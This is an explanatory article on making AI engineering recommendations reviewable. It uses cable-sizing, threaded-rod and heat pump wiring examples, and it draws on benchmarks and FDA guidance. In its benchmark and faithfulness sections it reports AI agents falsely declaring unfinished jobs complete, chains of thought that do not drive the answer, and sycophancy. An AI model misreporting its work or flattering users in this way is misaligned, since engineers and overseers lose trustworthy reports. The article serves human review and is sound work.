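# Making the reasoning behind AI engineering recommendations reviewable by human engineers

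## AI recommendations in engineering work

Engineers now receive recommendations from AI systems on conductor sizes, load cases, components and code changes. A recommendation here is an AI system's proposal for an engineering decision, which a person may accept, change or reject. It usually comes with stated reasoning, which is whatever the system gives as its reasons before the answer, after it or in a separate report. The reasons matter because engineering organisations expect to be able to trace and justify every design decision. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this expectation with the limited insight that language models give into how they reach an output. It also shows that such models can be used in many parts of a project, including drafting requirements and finding contradictions among them, system design, writing test cases and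 assembling the release documents.

### Four kinds of system and the reasons they offer

The kind of system behind a recommendation determines what an engineer can examine. For example, suppose a copper cable in a single-phase 230-volt circuit must carry 32 amperes over 40 metres, and the project allows a voltage drop of at most 3%. The drop is 2LIρ/A, where L is the length, I the current, ρ the resistivity of copper (about 0.0175 Ω·mm²/m) and A the cross-section of the conductor; the factor 2 accounts for the return path. A 6 mm² conductor loses 7.5 volts, or 3.2%, and fails. The next standard size, 10 mm², loses 4.5 volts, or 1.9%, and passes. Four different systems might all recommend 10 mm² but give the engineer quite different material to review.

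| Kind of system | What it can offer as reasons for 10 mm² |
|---|---|
| Rule-based system | The rules that fired: 3.2% exceeds the 3% limit, so take the next size up |
| Numerical model trained on data | A prediction of 10 mm² and an estimate of how often such predictions are wrong |
| Language model | Written reasons: a paragraph about current, length and voltage drop |
| Language-model agent that calls engineering software | Written reasons, plus an execution log with the inputs to the voltage-drop calculation and its result |

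The rule-based system is easy to follow for one cable, but large rule-based systems are harder. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), a study of AI agents at an aerospace manufacturer, draws on earlier research to report that practising engineers call even fully explicit rule systems black boxes, because the chains of rules in a complex product grow beyond what anyone can follow.

A numerical model produces no chain of reasoning for an engineer to review. Engineers often use one as a surrogate, a fast approximation to a slow simulation, and the whole calculation happens inside a neural network. The surrogate's error estimate helps an engineer decide how much margin to add, but it gives no reason to choose one cable over another, and it holds only for cases that resemble the data it was based on.

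### How a language model produces its reasons

A language model works from the text in its context window, which holds the operator's standing instructions, the engineer's question and everything the model has generated so far. The model uses this text to compute a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one token, and the software appends it to the context window. These steps repeat until the procedure picks a token that marks the end of the response. Because of the sampling, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

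A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. It helps because each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that starts badly tends to continue badly. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues illustrate this by asking how long three T-shirts take to dry if one takes five hours. A model that answers immediately may multiply and give fifteen hours. A model that writes intermediate text can first write that the shirts hang side by side, and then answer five.

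A tool call is also text, in a fixed format that gives the name of a function and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the context window, where the model can use it in generating its next tokens. In another example from the same study, a model asked for the yield strength of a titanium alloy at 400 °C gives about 880 MPa without a tool, which is a room-temperature value, and 620 MPa when it calls a materials database. *DUCTILE* uses a working definition of an agent as a system that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The study's own agent, which processes aerospace loads, leaves the calculations to verified software.

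The execution log records the inputs, tool calls, generated code and results of that loop. The surrounding software writes it as the events occur. But the model generates its written reasons by the same token-by-token process as its answer, and no part of that process inspects the model's internal computation and transcribes it. A stated reason such as "I chose 10 mm² because of the voltage drop" is therefore generated text, just like the answer "10 mm²".

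A chain of thought can shape a model's answer because it is in the context window while the model generates that answer. An explanation generated afterwards cannot have shaped the answer, though it may still be correct. The log shows that a voltage-drop function ran with a length of 40 metres, but checking whether that length was right requires the drawings.

### Do, check, approve

In engineering work, one engineer ordinarily does the work, a second checks it, and a third, with the authority to release it, approves it. An AI recommendation usually enters at the first step. Otten and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy for language models, modelled on the levels of driving automation. At the "Assisted" level, the model only improves what the engineer has supplied. At "Guided", it proposes alternatives or parameter settings, and the engineer must explicitly approve each one. At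 "Supervised", it carries out a defined task while people monitor it, and at "Fully Automated", it works without human monitoring. Recommendations, as the term is used here, belong to the "Guided" level.

The levels and the impact of a wrong output together determine the risk class. Otten and colleagues put design proposals in the medium class, which requires explicit validation and a person to confirm the result. They put consistency checks and design-review assistants in the low class. The low class is questionable for an assistant that replaces the human checker, because an error it misses goes straight to approval.

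Even at the "Guided" level, the route changes. The engineer at the first step used to work through the problem and could answer the checker's questions about it. An engineer who accepts a recommendation has not done that work and is already a reviewer, so the checker is reviewing something that no colleague worked out. People are still legally responsible for the approval. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues therefore require the system to link every file to the step that generated it, with the arguments, the program output and the time, so that the people who check and approve have evidence of their own.

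### How often the recommendations fail

Reviewing the reasoning behind AI recommendations would matter less if the recommendations were nearly always right. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EngDesign, a benchmark that tests AI models on 101 design tasks in nine domains, including control systems, structures, robotics and analog chips. The tasks have no answer key because many designs can work. For example, many different controllers can hold a tank at the right temperature. The model fills in a form with its step-by-step reasoning and a set of design values or code. A script then runs the design through suitable engineering software, such as a circuit simulator or a finite-element program, and returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 with partial credit, and a log. The simulation tests only the design, so a pass doesn't show whether the model's reasoning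 was sound.

Guo and colleagues ran twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 three times on each task. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average pass rate, at 34.4%, compared with 15.7% for GPT-4o. No model passed any of the analog-chip tasks. Results also varied between runs. Of the tasks that o3 passed at least once, it passed only 61% all three times. When o3 received the simulation results and could revise its design, its pass rate rose to almost 60% after ten rounds, on a subset of 71 tasks.

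They also labelled the errors in three models' failed responses. Missing domain knowledge and violated constraints made up roughly 55 to 67% of the labels, while miscalculation never exceeded 9%. If that pattern carries over to practice, an engineer who reviews a recommendation by redoing the arithmetic is checking for the least common kind of error.

The 2025 scores no longer describe current systems. In February 2026, *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported results for newer models on 92 of the tasks. Working from text alone, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 53.2 and GPT-5.2 averaged 51.9. GPT-5.2 rose to 65.4 inside an agent that monitors a simulation and corrects the design while the simulation runs. These averages include partial credit, so comparing them with the older pass rates does not measure progress. In September 2026, *RRSI*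 (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported a 4.9-point gain on 61 EngDesign tasks from improving the software around Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that scores on the benchmark could still improve.

In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a standard method produced a bad design. The task was to tune a controller for a magnetic levitation system, with an overshoot below 20% and a phase margin (a measure of distance from instability) above 45 degrees. The Ziegler–Nichols tuning rules, applied to a simplified model that understates how far the system's response lags, gave an overshoot of 35% and a margin of 32 degrees. A written justification that cited Ziegler–Nichols would probably look sound to many engineers, and the problem only became apparent in simulation.

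Newer benchmarks are closer to engineers' daily work. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) count only 13 EngDesign tasks as professional physical engineering. They regard earlier engineering benchmarks as close to saturation, but their figures for this come from test sets other than EngDesign. On one of these, the 47 optimisation tasks of *Frontier-Eng* (2026), the best agent now beats the baseline solution 97.9% of the time, though beating a baseline is a modest achievement. The 85 tasks in *PLE* give an agent a project folder of 61 files on average and ask for the memos, calculation workbooks or drawings that a licensed reviewer would sign. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5.5 running in the agent software Claude Code, earned a mean score of 50.6%. Part of the benchmark also scores economy, because one wiring design may cost over a fifth more to install than another even when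 both comply with the code.

Reviewers can learn more from how an agent fails than from its score. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu et al., 2026) tested agents on 306 tasks in professional engineering software, where Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 44.7 points out of 100. The weaker models mostly failed by running out of turns, while the two strongest mostly failed by declaring the job finished when it was not. This was how 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's ended. In one run, the agent gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the source circuit board, but listed all requirements as met in its final report.

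Engineers reviewing an AI's work also need more than a log of a clean run. In *SimuVerity* (2026), agents built models in the block-diagram simulator Simulink. Across six systems, 68.65% of runs produced a model that executed, but only 47.85% passed the check for a qualified engineering implementation.

### Three questions about stated reasoning

An engineer who receives a report like the one on the mounting hole can ask three questions about its reasoning. The first is whether the reasoning is consistent, its steps follow, and the recommendation follows from them. The second is whether a competent engineer can judge the reasoning on its grounds, in the time available, without taking the system's word for it. The third is whether the reasoning is what drove the output, a property researchers call faithfulness.

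A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. The language model in the cable example might set out the voltage-drop calculation correctly, in four lines that any electrical engineer can check, and still have produced "10 mm²" because that size appears most often in similar texts. This does no harm on the 40-metre run. On an 80-metre run, where 10 mm² fails the voltage-drop limit and 16 mm² passes, the model could produce 10 mm² again for the same reason and give a new justification for it.

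## What makes a chain of reasoning logically coherent

Stated reasoning is logically coherent if it is consistent and leads step by step to the recommendation, but its premises may still be false. An engineer who has checked only for coherence doesn't yet know whether the premises hold for the job at hand or whether anything is missing from the argument.

### Consistency, validity, completeness and soundness

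A small job shows how reasoning can have one of these properties without another. An engineer must hang a 20 kN pump from a single threaded steel rod, and the project allows a tensile stress of at most 150 N/mm². Stress is load divided by area, so the rod needs at least 133 mm² of steel.

A set of statements is *consistent* if all of them could be true together. A report that gives the pump's weight as 20 kN on one page and 12 kN on another is inconsistent. But consistency is not enough. A report could say that the pump weighs 20 kN, the stress limit is 150 N/mm², the supplier stocks 16 mm rod, and the engineer should therefore use 16 mm rod. These statements do not conflict, and 16 mm may even be the right size, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

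A step is *valid* if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true, and an argument is valid if all its steps are. For example, it is valid to argue that a 14 mm rod has a cross-section of 154 mm², that a 20,000 N load therefore produces a stress of 130 N/mm², and that the stress in the full cross-section is therefore below the limit. The rod would still be too thin, because threads cut into the steel. A standard 14 mm thread leaves only about 115 mm² to carry the load, which raises the stress to 174 N/mm².

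An argument is *complete* here if it includes every fact and rule that could change the recommendation. The argument for the 14 mm rod is incomplete because it omits the rule about threads. To get from "the full cross-section is strong enough" to "use this rod", it needs the premise that no other rule applies. The last step is invalid without that premise, but the premise is false because the thread rule applies. It is still better to state the premise, because a reviewer can then dispute it.

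An argument is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true of the case at hand. Suppose the engineer adds the rule about threads and chooses a 16 mm rod, which has a cross-section of about 157 mm² at the thread, so the stress is 127 N/mm². The argument is now valid and no rule is missing. But if the 20 kN is the weight of the empty pump, and the pump weighs 28 kN when full of water, the stress is really 178 N/mm². Someone has to check the pump's data sheet to find this error, because rereading the argument will not reveal it.

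The recommendation must also match the reasoning. The reasoning in a report can justify a 16 mm rod while the parts schedule lists a 14 mm rod, and the installer works from the schedule. Logical coherence covers consistency, validity and this match between reasoning and recommendation. Completeness and soundness depend on the codes, the site and the equipment, so nobody can establish them from the text alone.

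### A heat pump circuit

Gass and Lucietto (2026), in *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, followed an AI tool's advice on wiring two heat pumps in a house. Article 440 of the National Electrical Code, the standard US rulebook for electrical installations, covers such equipment. Each outdoor unit has a data plate with two limits. The minimum circuit ampacity is the smallest current-carrying capacity allowed for the supply conductors, and the maximum overcurrent protection is the largest breaker or fuse allowed to protect the circuit. On the larger unit, these are 22 A and 30 A.

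The designer gave the AI tool the figures from the data plates, and it proposed 12 AWG copper. (AWG is American wire gauge, in which a lower number means a thicker wire.) Gass and Lucietto worked from a reconstructed dialogue, and in their account the AI's argument amounts to this:

1. The data plate gives a minimum circuit ampacity of 22 A and a maximum overcurrent protection of 30 A.
2. Residential installations of this kind commonly use 12 AWG copper in NM-B cable, a plastic-sheathed cable for indoor wiring.
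3. A breaker with a rating close to the minimum circuit ampacity suits such a circuit.
4. Therefore, use 12 AWG copper in NM-B cable with a 25 A breaker.

These premises do not conflict, and 25 A lies between the two limits on the plate. However, premise 2 describes what installers usually do, while the conclusion needs a rule about what this circuit requires. No step compares the 22 A with the wire's capacity, and no premise mentions that the unit is outdoors. In some answers, the AI also proposed a single-pole breaker, although a 240-volt circuit of this type needs a two-pole one. Gass and Lucietto attribute the failure to incomplete reasoning rather than wrong arithmetic, which fits this example.

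The designer then challenged the proposal point by point. When the designer asked for a justification against the Code's ampacity tables, the AI moved to 10 AWG. When the designer raised the outdoor location, it replaced the NM-B cable with THHN/THWN-2, single insulated wires that suit wet places and run inside a conduit. In the same form as before, the correction to the conductor is:

1. The data plate gives a minimum circuit ampacity of 22 A and a maximum overcurrent protection of 30 A.
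2. The conductor must carry at least 125% of the minimum circuit ampacity, which is 27.5 A.
3. 12 AWG copper is good for only 20 A in this application.
4. 10 AWG copper is good for 30 A.
5. Therefore, use 10 AWG copper with a 30 A breaker.

This argument is coherent because its premises are consistent, the conclusion follows from them, and the final design matches the conclusion. It is also more convincing than the AI's argument because it rests on rules rather than habit. But premises 2 and 3 are doubtful.

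### Testing the correction

Premise 2 adds 25% to the figure on the data plate. Whether that is right depends on how the manufacturer arrived at the figure. Mitsubishi Electric's *MCA and MOP/MOCP Explanation* (2020) gives the formula:

minimum circuit ampacity = 1.25 × compressor current + fan current + other loads

A unit with a 16 A compressor and a 2 A fan has a minimum circuit ampacity of 22 A, which already includes the 25% allowance on the compressor current. Multiplying by 1.25 again gives 27.5 A and counts the allowance twice. Mitsubishi Electric asks only for a supply wire that can carry at least the amperage on the unit's nameplate.

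The wording of the Code's Article 440, whose 2008 edition is reproduced in Solar365's *440-Air-Conditioning and Refrigerating Equipment*, supports this reading. It requires the conductors to a single compressor to carry 125% of the compressor's rated current. For a unit with several motors, it adds 25% of the largest motor's current. The manufacturer must use these same rules to calculate the ampacity marked on the unit's data plate, and Section 440.35 requires conductors that carry at least that ampacity.

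*Fundamental 2023 NEC Calculations*, a training text for electricians from Mike Holt Enterprises, has examples showing that the 2023 edition of the NEC works the same way. In one, an air conditioner with a minimum circuit ampacity of 24 A gets 12 AWG copper, which carries 25 A, and the installer doesn't have to calculate anything. In another, the unit is marked 31.4 A and the correct answer is 10 AWG, which carries 35 A. The designer's rule would have raised 31.4 A to 39.25 A and led to 8 AWG, which is one of the wrong answers listed.

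The premise is also wrong under the newer product standard, which has governed the testing of this equipment since January 2024. According to HVAC School's *Why the Breaker Size May Be Lower than the MCA*, the newer standard keeps the factor of 1.25 but requires manufacturers to measure the current over a wider range of conditions. The figure on the plate can therefore be higher than any current the unit will ever draw, so there is even less reason to add 25% to it.

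The 125% rule applies to the equipment load, not to the minimum circuit ampacity. In another example from Mike Holt Enterprises, an ordinary motor has a full-load current of 22 A, so the installer multiplies by 1.25, rounds the result to 28 A and chooses 10 AWG. Gass and Lucietto state the rule correctly in one place but apply it to the minimum circuit ampacity in another. The switch is easy to miss because both quantities are in amperes and appear in the same part of the calculation.

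Premise 3 has a similar flaw. Section 240.4(D) of the Code does set a limit of 20 A for 12 AWG copper and 30 A for 10 AWG, but this limit applies to the breaker, and section 240.4(G) makes an exception for air-conditioning equipment. In the 24 A example, Mike Holt Enterprises puts a 40 A breaker on a 12 AWG conductor. The NC Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Air-Conditioning and Refrigerating Equipment Branch Circuit Ampacity and Protection* (2018), a North Carolina ruling on the 2017 Code, confirms that a heat pump's breaker may exceed the ampacity of its conductors. Compressors of this kind typically contain a thermal device that protects against overload, so the breaker only has to protect against short circuits and ground faults.

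Without these two premises, the question is whether the conductor can carry 22 A, which depends on the wiring method. The Code's ampacity table has three columns, for conductor temperatures of 60, 75 and 90 °C. The values below come from *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 6 Meeting Output* (2024) by NFPA, the association that publishes the Code. *Sizing Conductors, Part VI* (Miller, 2011) explains that NM cable must stay within the 60 °C column even if its insulation and terminals are rated for higher temperatures. Wires in conduit can use the 75 °C column if the terminals have that rating, which Mike Holt Enterprises gives as the basis for heating and cooling equipment.

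| Wiring method and conditions | 12 AWG copper | 10 AWG copper | Does 12 AWG carry 22 A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NM-B cable | 20 A | 30 A | No |
| THWN-2 in conduit, 75 °C terminals | 25 A | 35 A | Yes |
| THWN-2 in conduit, 60 °C terminals | 20 A | 30 A | No |
| THWN-2 in conduit, 75 °C terminals, 57 °C surroundings | 21.3 A | 28.4 A | No |

The last row applies a heat correction of 0.71 to the 90 °C column. *Sizing Conductors, Part XLI* (Miller, 2014) used this factor for a conduit in direct sun just above a roof. The other rows assume an ambient temperature of 30 °C and no more than three current-carrying conductors in the conduit.

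The required conductor size can depend on which temperature column applies. In EC&M's *Air-Conditioning and Refrigeration Equipment*, an 18 A compressor needs a conductor for 22.5 A, and 12 AWG is enough at 75 °C. EC&M's *Stumped by the Code?* (2022) starts from the same 22.5 A but uses the 60 °C column, which requires 10 AWG. Both calculations are valid, but a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the terminal rating had determined the conductor size.

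The designer was right to reject the AI's proposal. 12 AWG copper in NM-B cable carries 20 A, less than the 22 A on the nameplate, and the cable is not suitable for outdoor use. The final 10 AWG design meets the Code's ampacity requirement, which is a minimum. But once the designer switched to wires in conduit, 12 AWG would have been enough with 75 °C terminals in ordinary temperatures, so the reason in the paper's table, "per 125% MCA", does not require the thicker wire. The review was therefore coherent but unsound, although the final design was acceptable.

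On this job, the mistake led only to a few metres of slightly thicker copper. It could matter more elsewhere, since a reviewer who applies the same premise to the 31.4 A unit would reject a compliant design. Gass and Lucietto also offer the case as teaching material, so students may learn the mistaken premise along with the habit of questioning AI output.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the smaller heat pump. According to the text, 12 AWG met the ampacity requirement and the designer chose 10 AWG to keep the two installations alike, but the table attributes the 10 AWG to the 125% rule. The text gives the AI's initial breaker suggestion as 30 A, while the table lists 20 A as the initial suggestion and 25 A as the revised one. Anyone can find these inconsistencies by comparing the text with the table, without consulting the Code.

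### What a machine can check

Software can test much of this. The simplest checks recompute the arithmetic and the units. A program can confirm that 1.25 × 22 is 27.5 and reject a line that adds volts to amperes. It can also compare the last line of the reasoning with the parts list, and would catch a 14 mm rod on the list where the last line has 16 mm.

A units check would not have caught the error in premise 2, because minimum circuit ampacity and motor current are both measured in amperes. A stricter program could have caught it by storing them as different kinds of quantity and allowing the factor of 1.25 only for the motor current. But someone who already knew the difference would have had to write that rule.

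Software can also find contradictions between rules if someone first writes the rules in a formal language. HVAC School describes a heat pump with a minimum circuit ampacity of 29 A, a recommended breaker of 25 A and a maximum fuse of 49 A. Mitsubishi Electric, the manufacturer, had advised in 2020 that the breaker must exceed the minimum circuit ampacity. Written as formulas, the manufacturer's rule is "breaker > 29" and the recommendation is "breaker = 25", and no number satisfies both. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of rules, would report the conflict. Researchers have used a solver to check rules for railway data.

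But the solver cannot determine which of the two rules to give up. On this job, one inspector rejected the 25 A breaker and demanded 30 A, and the next rejected the 30 A breaker as too large. HVAC School settled the matter with an application note from the manufacturer, whose engineers were confident that the equipment would never reach the calculated 29 A and considered a smaller breaker acceptable. Neither formula includes this judgement about how the machine behaves.

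Omissions are harder for a machine to find than contradictions. Suppose a rule base contains the 20 A limit for 12 AWG copper but lacks the exception for air-conditioning equipment. A solver will then give a valid proof that a 12 AWG conductor on a 30 A breaker violates the Code, even where the exception allows it. Similarly, if the program applies the article on ordinary motors to a unit that falls under Article 440, its calculations will be correct but based on the wrong rules.

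A checklist helps catch omissions that people already know about. For a heat pump circuit, software could reject any recommendation that does not state the wiring method, the terminal rating, the surrounding temperature and the number of breaker poles. That would have stopped the AI's first proposal. But the checklist covers only what the engineers who wrote it thought to include. A language model can also search for missing rules, but an engineer has to check its suggestions too.

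| What to check | Can a machine check it? | In the heat pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and units | Yes | Passes: 1.25 × 22 A is 27.5 A |
| Match between reasoning and recommendation | Yes, if both are in a fixed format | Passes: both give 10 AWG |
| Contradictions between rules | Yes, once someone has formalised the rules | Finds nothing in the correction |
| Missing rule or constraint | Only if it is on a checklist | The exception in section 240.4(G) is missing |
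| Right rule for this quantity | Only if someone has encoded the difference | The 125% belongs to the motor current |

### How often answers depart from their steps

A recommendation is easy to check against its reasoning when both end in a number, but most stated reasoning is prose. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a test for prose called forward consistency. The researchers had a language model write lines of reasoning that might have led a student to a particular wrong answer to a math problem. They then hid the answer and asked the model to continue the reasoning, following the student's logic without correcting it. If the model arrived at the same wrong answer, the reasoning contained enough information to produce it.

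The main score is the share of cases in which the two answers match. The remaining cases fall into two groups: those where the model repaired the mistake and gave the correct answer, and those where it gave some other answer. The distinction matters because a model that repairs an argument without saying so is a poor judge of whether the argument supports its conclusion.

An engineer can apply the same test to a recommendation by removing "10 AWG" from the designer's correction, giving the remaining premises to a colleague, and asking which conductor follows. The colleague will answer 10 AWG, so the correction passes even though two of its premises are doubtful. The test measures only whether the steps lead to the answer. Reasoning for a wrong answer can therefore get a perfect score, and the test was designed for such reasoning.

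Large-scale measurements suggest that steps that contribute little to the answer are a more common problem than open contradiction. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares the steps in a model's chain of thought with an internal signal that estimates whether the model has already settled on an answer. The paper sorts 168,302 mismatches between the two into five types. In the most common type, which made up 58% of the total, the model kept writing steps that barely changed the signal after it had stabilised. That share varied by model, from 37.4% for DS-R1-32B to 75.4% for Qwen-3.5-9B.

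These percentages describe the kinds of mismatch. They do not measure how often an answer contradicts its own steps, because all 168,302 events were mismatches to begin with. The internal signal is also only an estimate, and whether the steps caused the answer is a separate question. Many of these steps look like normal reasoning, so a reviewer who searches the text for contradictions will probably find nothing wrong with them.

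In engineering work, the final report may not match the state of the design. In *EngiWorld*, for example, some agents declared unfinished jobs complete. A report that lists every requirement as met can be internally consistent even when it is wrong, and a reviewer can find the error only by opening the design file.

### Coherence as evidence of correctness

People often take coherent reasoning as a sign that the answer is right, with some justification. Incoherent reasoning doesn't support its conclusion, so a reviewer who finds it has good reason to send the recommendation back. A false premise also sometimes contradicts another part of the argument, particularly in a long calculation that uses the same quantity several times.

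How much a passed check is worth depends on how often wrong recommendations pass it too. Suppose that half of a system's recommendations are right, that 95% of the right ones come with coherent reasoning, and that only 30% of the wrong ones do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a coherent recommendation is right is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76

Checking for coherence has raised the probability that the recommendation is correct from 50% to 76%. Now suppose that the system writes well whether it is right or wrong, and that 90% of its wrong recommendations are coherent. The probability is then only 51%, so the check gives the engineer almost no information. These invented figures show why coherence may become a weaker sign of correctness as language models improve at writing faster than at engineering.

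Visible self-checking is not a reliable sign of coherent reasoning either. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compares 105 pairs of chains of thought, each pair on a problem that Llama3-8B got wrong and Qwen3-14B got right. In the failing chains, checking occurred together with repetitive patterns and an early commitment to an answer, so the researchers warn against reading frequent checking as deeper reasoning. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the problem's clauses they mentioned, so omitting clauses does not by itself explain the failures. However, because all the wrong answers came from one model and all the right ones from the other, some of the differences may reflect the models' writing styles.

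Comparing several answers gives stronger evidence than reading one. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency as a relation between a model's outputs. If two questions are related in a certain way, their answers must be related in a corresponding way. The score is 0 if the answers meet this condition and −1 if they do not, and calculating it often doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the copper cable in the earlier example, two wordings of the same question should produce the same cable size, and a longer run should never produce a smaller size.

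This kind of test can expose problems that are not visible in a single response. Pres and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion, though each answer may look coherent on its own. In the heat pump case, the AI moved to 10 AWG after the designer challenged it. The challenge included real information about the Code and the site, so the change does not prove sycophancy, but the AI's agreement is weak support for the 125% premise. A better test would be to ask the same question in fresh sessions, once with the designer's objection and once with an objection known to be wrong.

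Even a model that is consistent across many questions can be wrong. For example, a model that recommends 10 mm² for every cable gives the same answer however the question is worded, and never recommends a smaller cable for a longer run. To avoid such trivial solutions, Pres and colleagues combine the consistency score with a measure of performance against known answers or rewards.

A false premise passes consistency checks just as easily if the system applies it every time. A system that always multiplies the minimum circuit ampacity by 1.25 will recommend 10 AWG for the 22 A heat pump and 8 AWG for the 31.4 A air conditioner. Its answers will not depend on how the question is worded, and the conductor will never get thinner as the current rises. A reviewer would find the error only by comparing the 8 AWG with the published answer of 10 AWG.

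## What makes a recommendation reviewable

A reviewer needs a source outside the system to catch an error like the repeated 125%. A recommendation is reviewable if a competent engineer can, in the time available, judge it by the reasons behind it without having to trust the system. Reviewability therefore depends on the reviewer and the circumstances as well as the text. For example, an electrical engineer at a desk may be able to review a four-line calculation that a site manager cannot review while an electrician is waiting.

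### The parts of the definition

Applying the definition requires specifying who reviews the recommendation, what they receive, what they must decide, how long they have and how independent they are of the system. The copper cable from the opening example shows why each matters. It carries 32 amperes over 40 metres, the limit on voltage drop is 3%, and the system recommends a 10 mm² cross-section.

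The reviewer must know how voltage drop depends on a cable's length and cross-section, and that heat can limit the cable before voltage drop does. Someone without that knowledge can confirm the arithmetic but would not notice that the heat check is missing. A requirement that recommendations be reviewable should therefore state what qualifications the reviewer needs.

A cable size recommendation must include the current, the cable length, the voltage-drop limit, the formula and the source of each input. A report that gives only "10 mm² complies with the 3% limit" makes a claim without supporting it.

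The reviewer has to be able to accept, change or reject the recommendation, and changing it takes more information than accepting it. In this case, a 10 mm² cable stays within the limit up to about 61 metres. A reviewer who knows this can accept the cable even if the run might be 45 metres instead of 40, and will know to choose a thicker one if the panel moves to the far end of the building.

Checking one cable takes perhaps five minutes. At that rate, checking a building with 600 circuits would take 50 hours, so a set of recommendations can be too large to review even though each one is reviewable by itself.

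Independence means the reviewer can get the critical facts and at least one check from a source other than the AI system. For example, the reviewer can take the length from the drawing and the resistivity of copper from a handbook. Asking the same system whether 40 metres is right is not an independent check, because the answer comes from the same source.

### Transparency, traceability, explainability and auditability

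A recommendation can have any of these four properties and still not be reviewable, although engineers and regulators often use the four words to mean much the same thing as reviewability.

| Property | Meaning | Example where the cable is still not reviewable |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can see how the system works inside | The developer publishes all the model's parameters, but nobody can judge a cable from billions of numbers |
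| Traceability | People can follow each item back to its origin | The 40 metres links to a drawing, but the reviewer can't open the drawing |
| Explainability | The system can give an account that its user understands | "The run is long, so a thicker cable is safer" is clear but has no figures to check |
| Auditability | A third party can later establish who did what, and when | The log shows that an engineer approved the cable eleven seconds after opening the file, but it contains no calculation |

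Reviewability doesn't require all four either. Any electrical engineer with the drawing and the formula can judge a recommendation of 10 mm², even if it comes from a commercial model that nobody outside the company can inspect.

The terms also overlap in practice. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues list traceability and auditability as a single requirement for engineering agents. Their separate inspectability requirement is that engineers and auditors can directly inspect the prompts, plans, tool calls and intermediate files, with no hidden state. Both requirements make material available to reviewers without limiting how much there is to read.

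### The medical criterion

The most developed legal wording on reviewability comes from US medicine. Software for diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Some decision-support software is exempt, which the FDA traces to the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption's four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health care professional's decision without replacing their judgement. Under the fourth criterion, its purpose must include enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on those recommendations.

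The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. The table lists the information the FDA recommends including in the software or its labelling, with a possible counterpart for the cable.

| What the FDA recommends showing | Counterpart for the 10 mm² cable |
|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended user and the patient population | Sizes copper cables in single-phase 230-volt circuits, for electrical engineers |
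| The required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Current from the equipment's data sheet, length measured along the actual cable route |
| How the developers built and validated the method, with the data and the results | The voltage-drop formula and its source, or test results on similar circuits |
| Information about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | 32 A, 40 m and a drop of 1.9% against a limit of 3%, with the surrounding temperature unknown |

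The FDA wants this information in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against information overload, so the information most relevant to the decision should come first, with further detail available. The agency lists AI among the methods a developer might describe, so a statistical model can in principle meet the criterion.

Two of the agency's examples differ mainly in what the doctor receives. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program passes because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings on each drug's label. The depression program does none of this, so it fails.

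A large training dataset is not enough to make a recommendation reviewable. In another example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctors have the time and training to review its suggestions. The suggestions are still not reviewable, because the doctors cannot see which information the program took from the patient's record, whether the developers kept the development and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the suggestion.

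### Time pressure and automation

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers it unlikely that the professional would have time to review the basis for a recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, a program predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or a similar event from factors such as smoking and blood pressure, and the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for it. If the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

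The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The agency expects this bias to increase when there is little time to consider other information. It also considers the software's level of automation, but gives no scale for measuring it.

Until January 2026, the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software treated time pressure under its third criterion, which concerns the type of recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revised version moved it to the fourth, which concerns whether a professional can review the recommendation. One sentence still linked time pressure to the third criterion, which the National Law Review suggested might be an oversight.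 The FDA deleted that reference when it reissued the document on 29 January. Covington points out that the agency still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

A larger weakness is that the criterion concerns what the developer intends and what the software displays. A program can supply everything on the list without any evidence that doctors would notice a wrong recommendation. The FDA says only that developers may need to perform usability testing in some cases. Experiments are needed to find out whether people catch errors.

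### What carries over to engineering

Reviewability also depends on how much time the engineer has. A design office may have days to review a foundation, while a site engineer with a concrete truck waiting has minutes. If the AI recommends leaving out some of the reinforcement, a better explanation will not help that engineer much. The site needs either a rule that such changes wait for review or a set of alternatives that someone has already reviewed.

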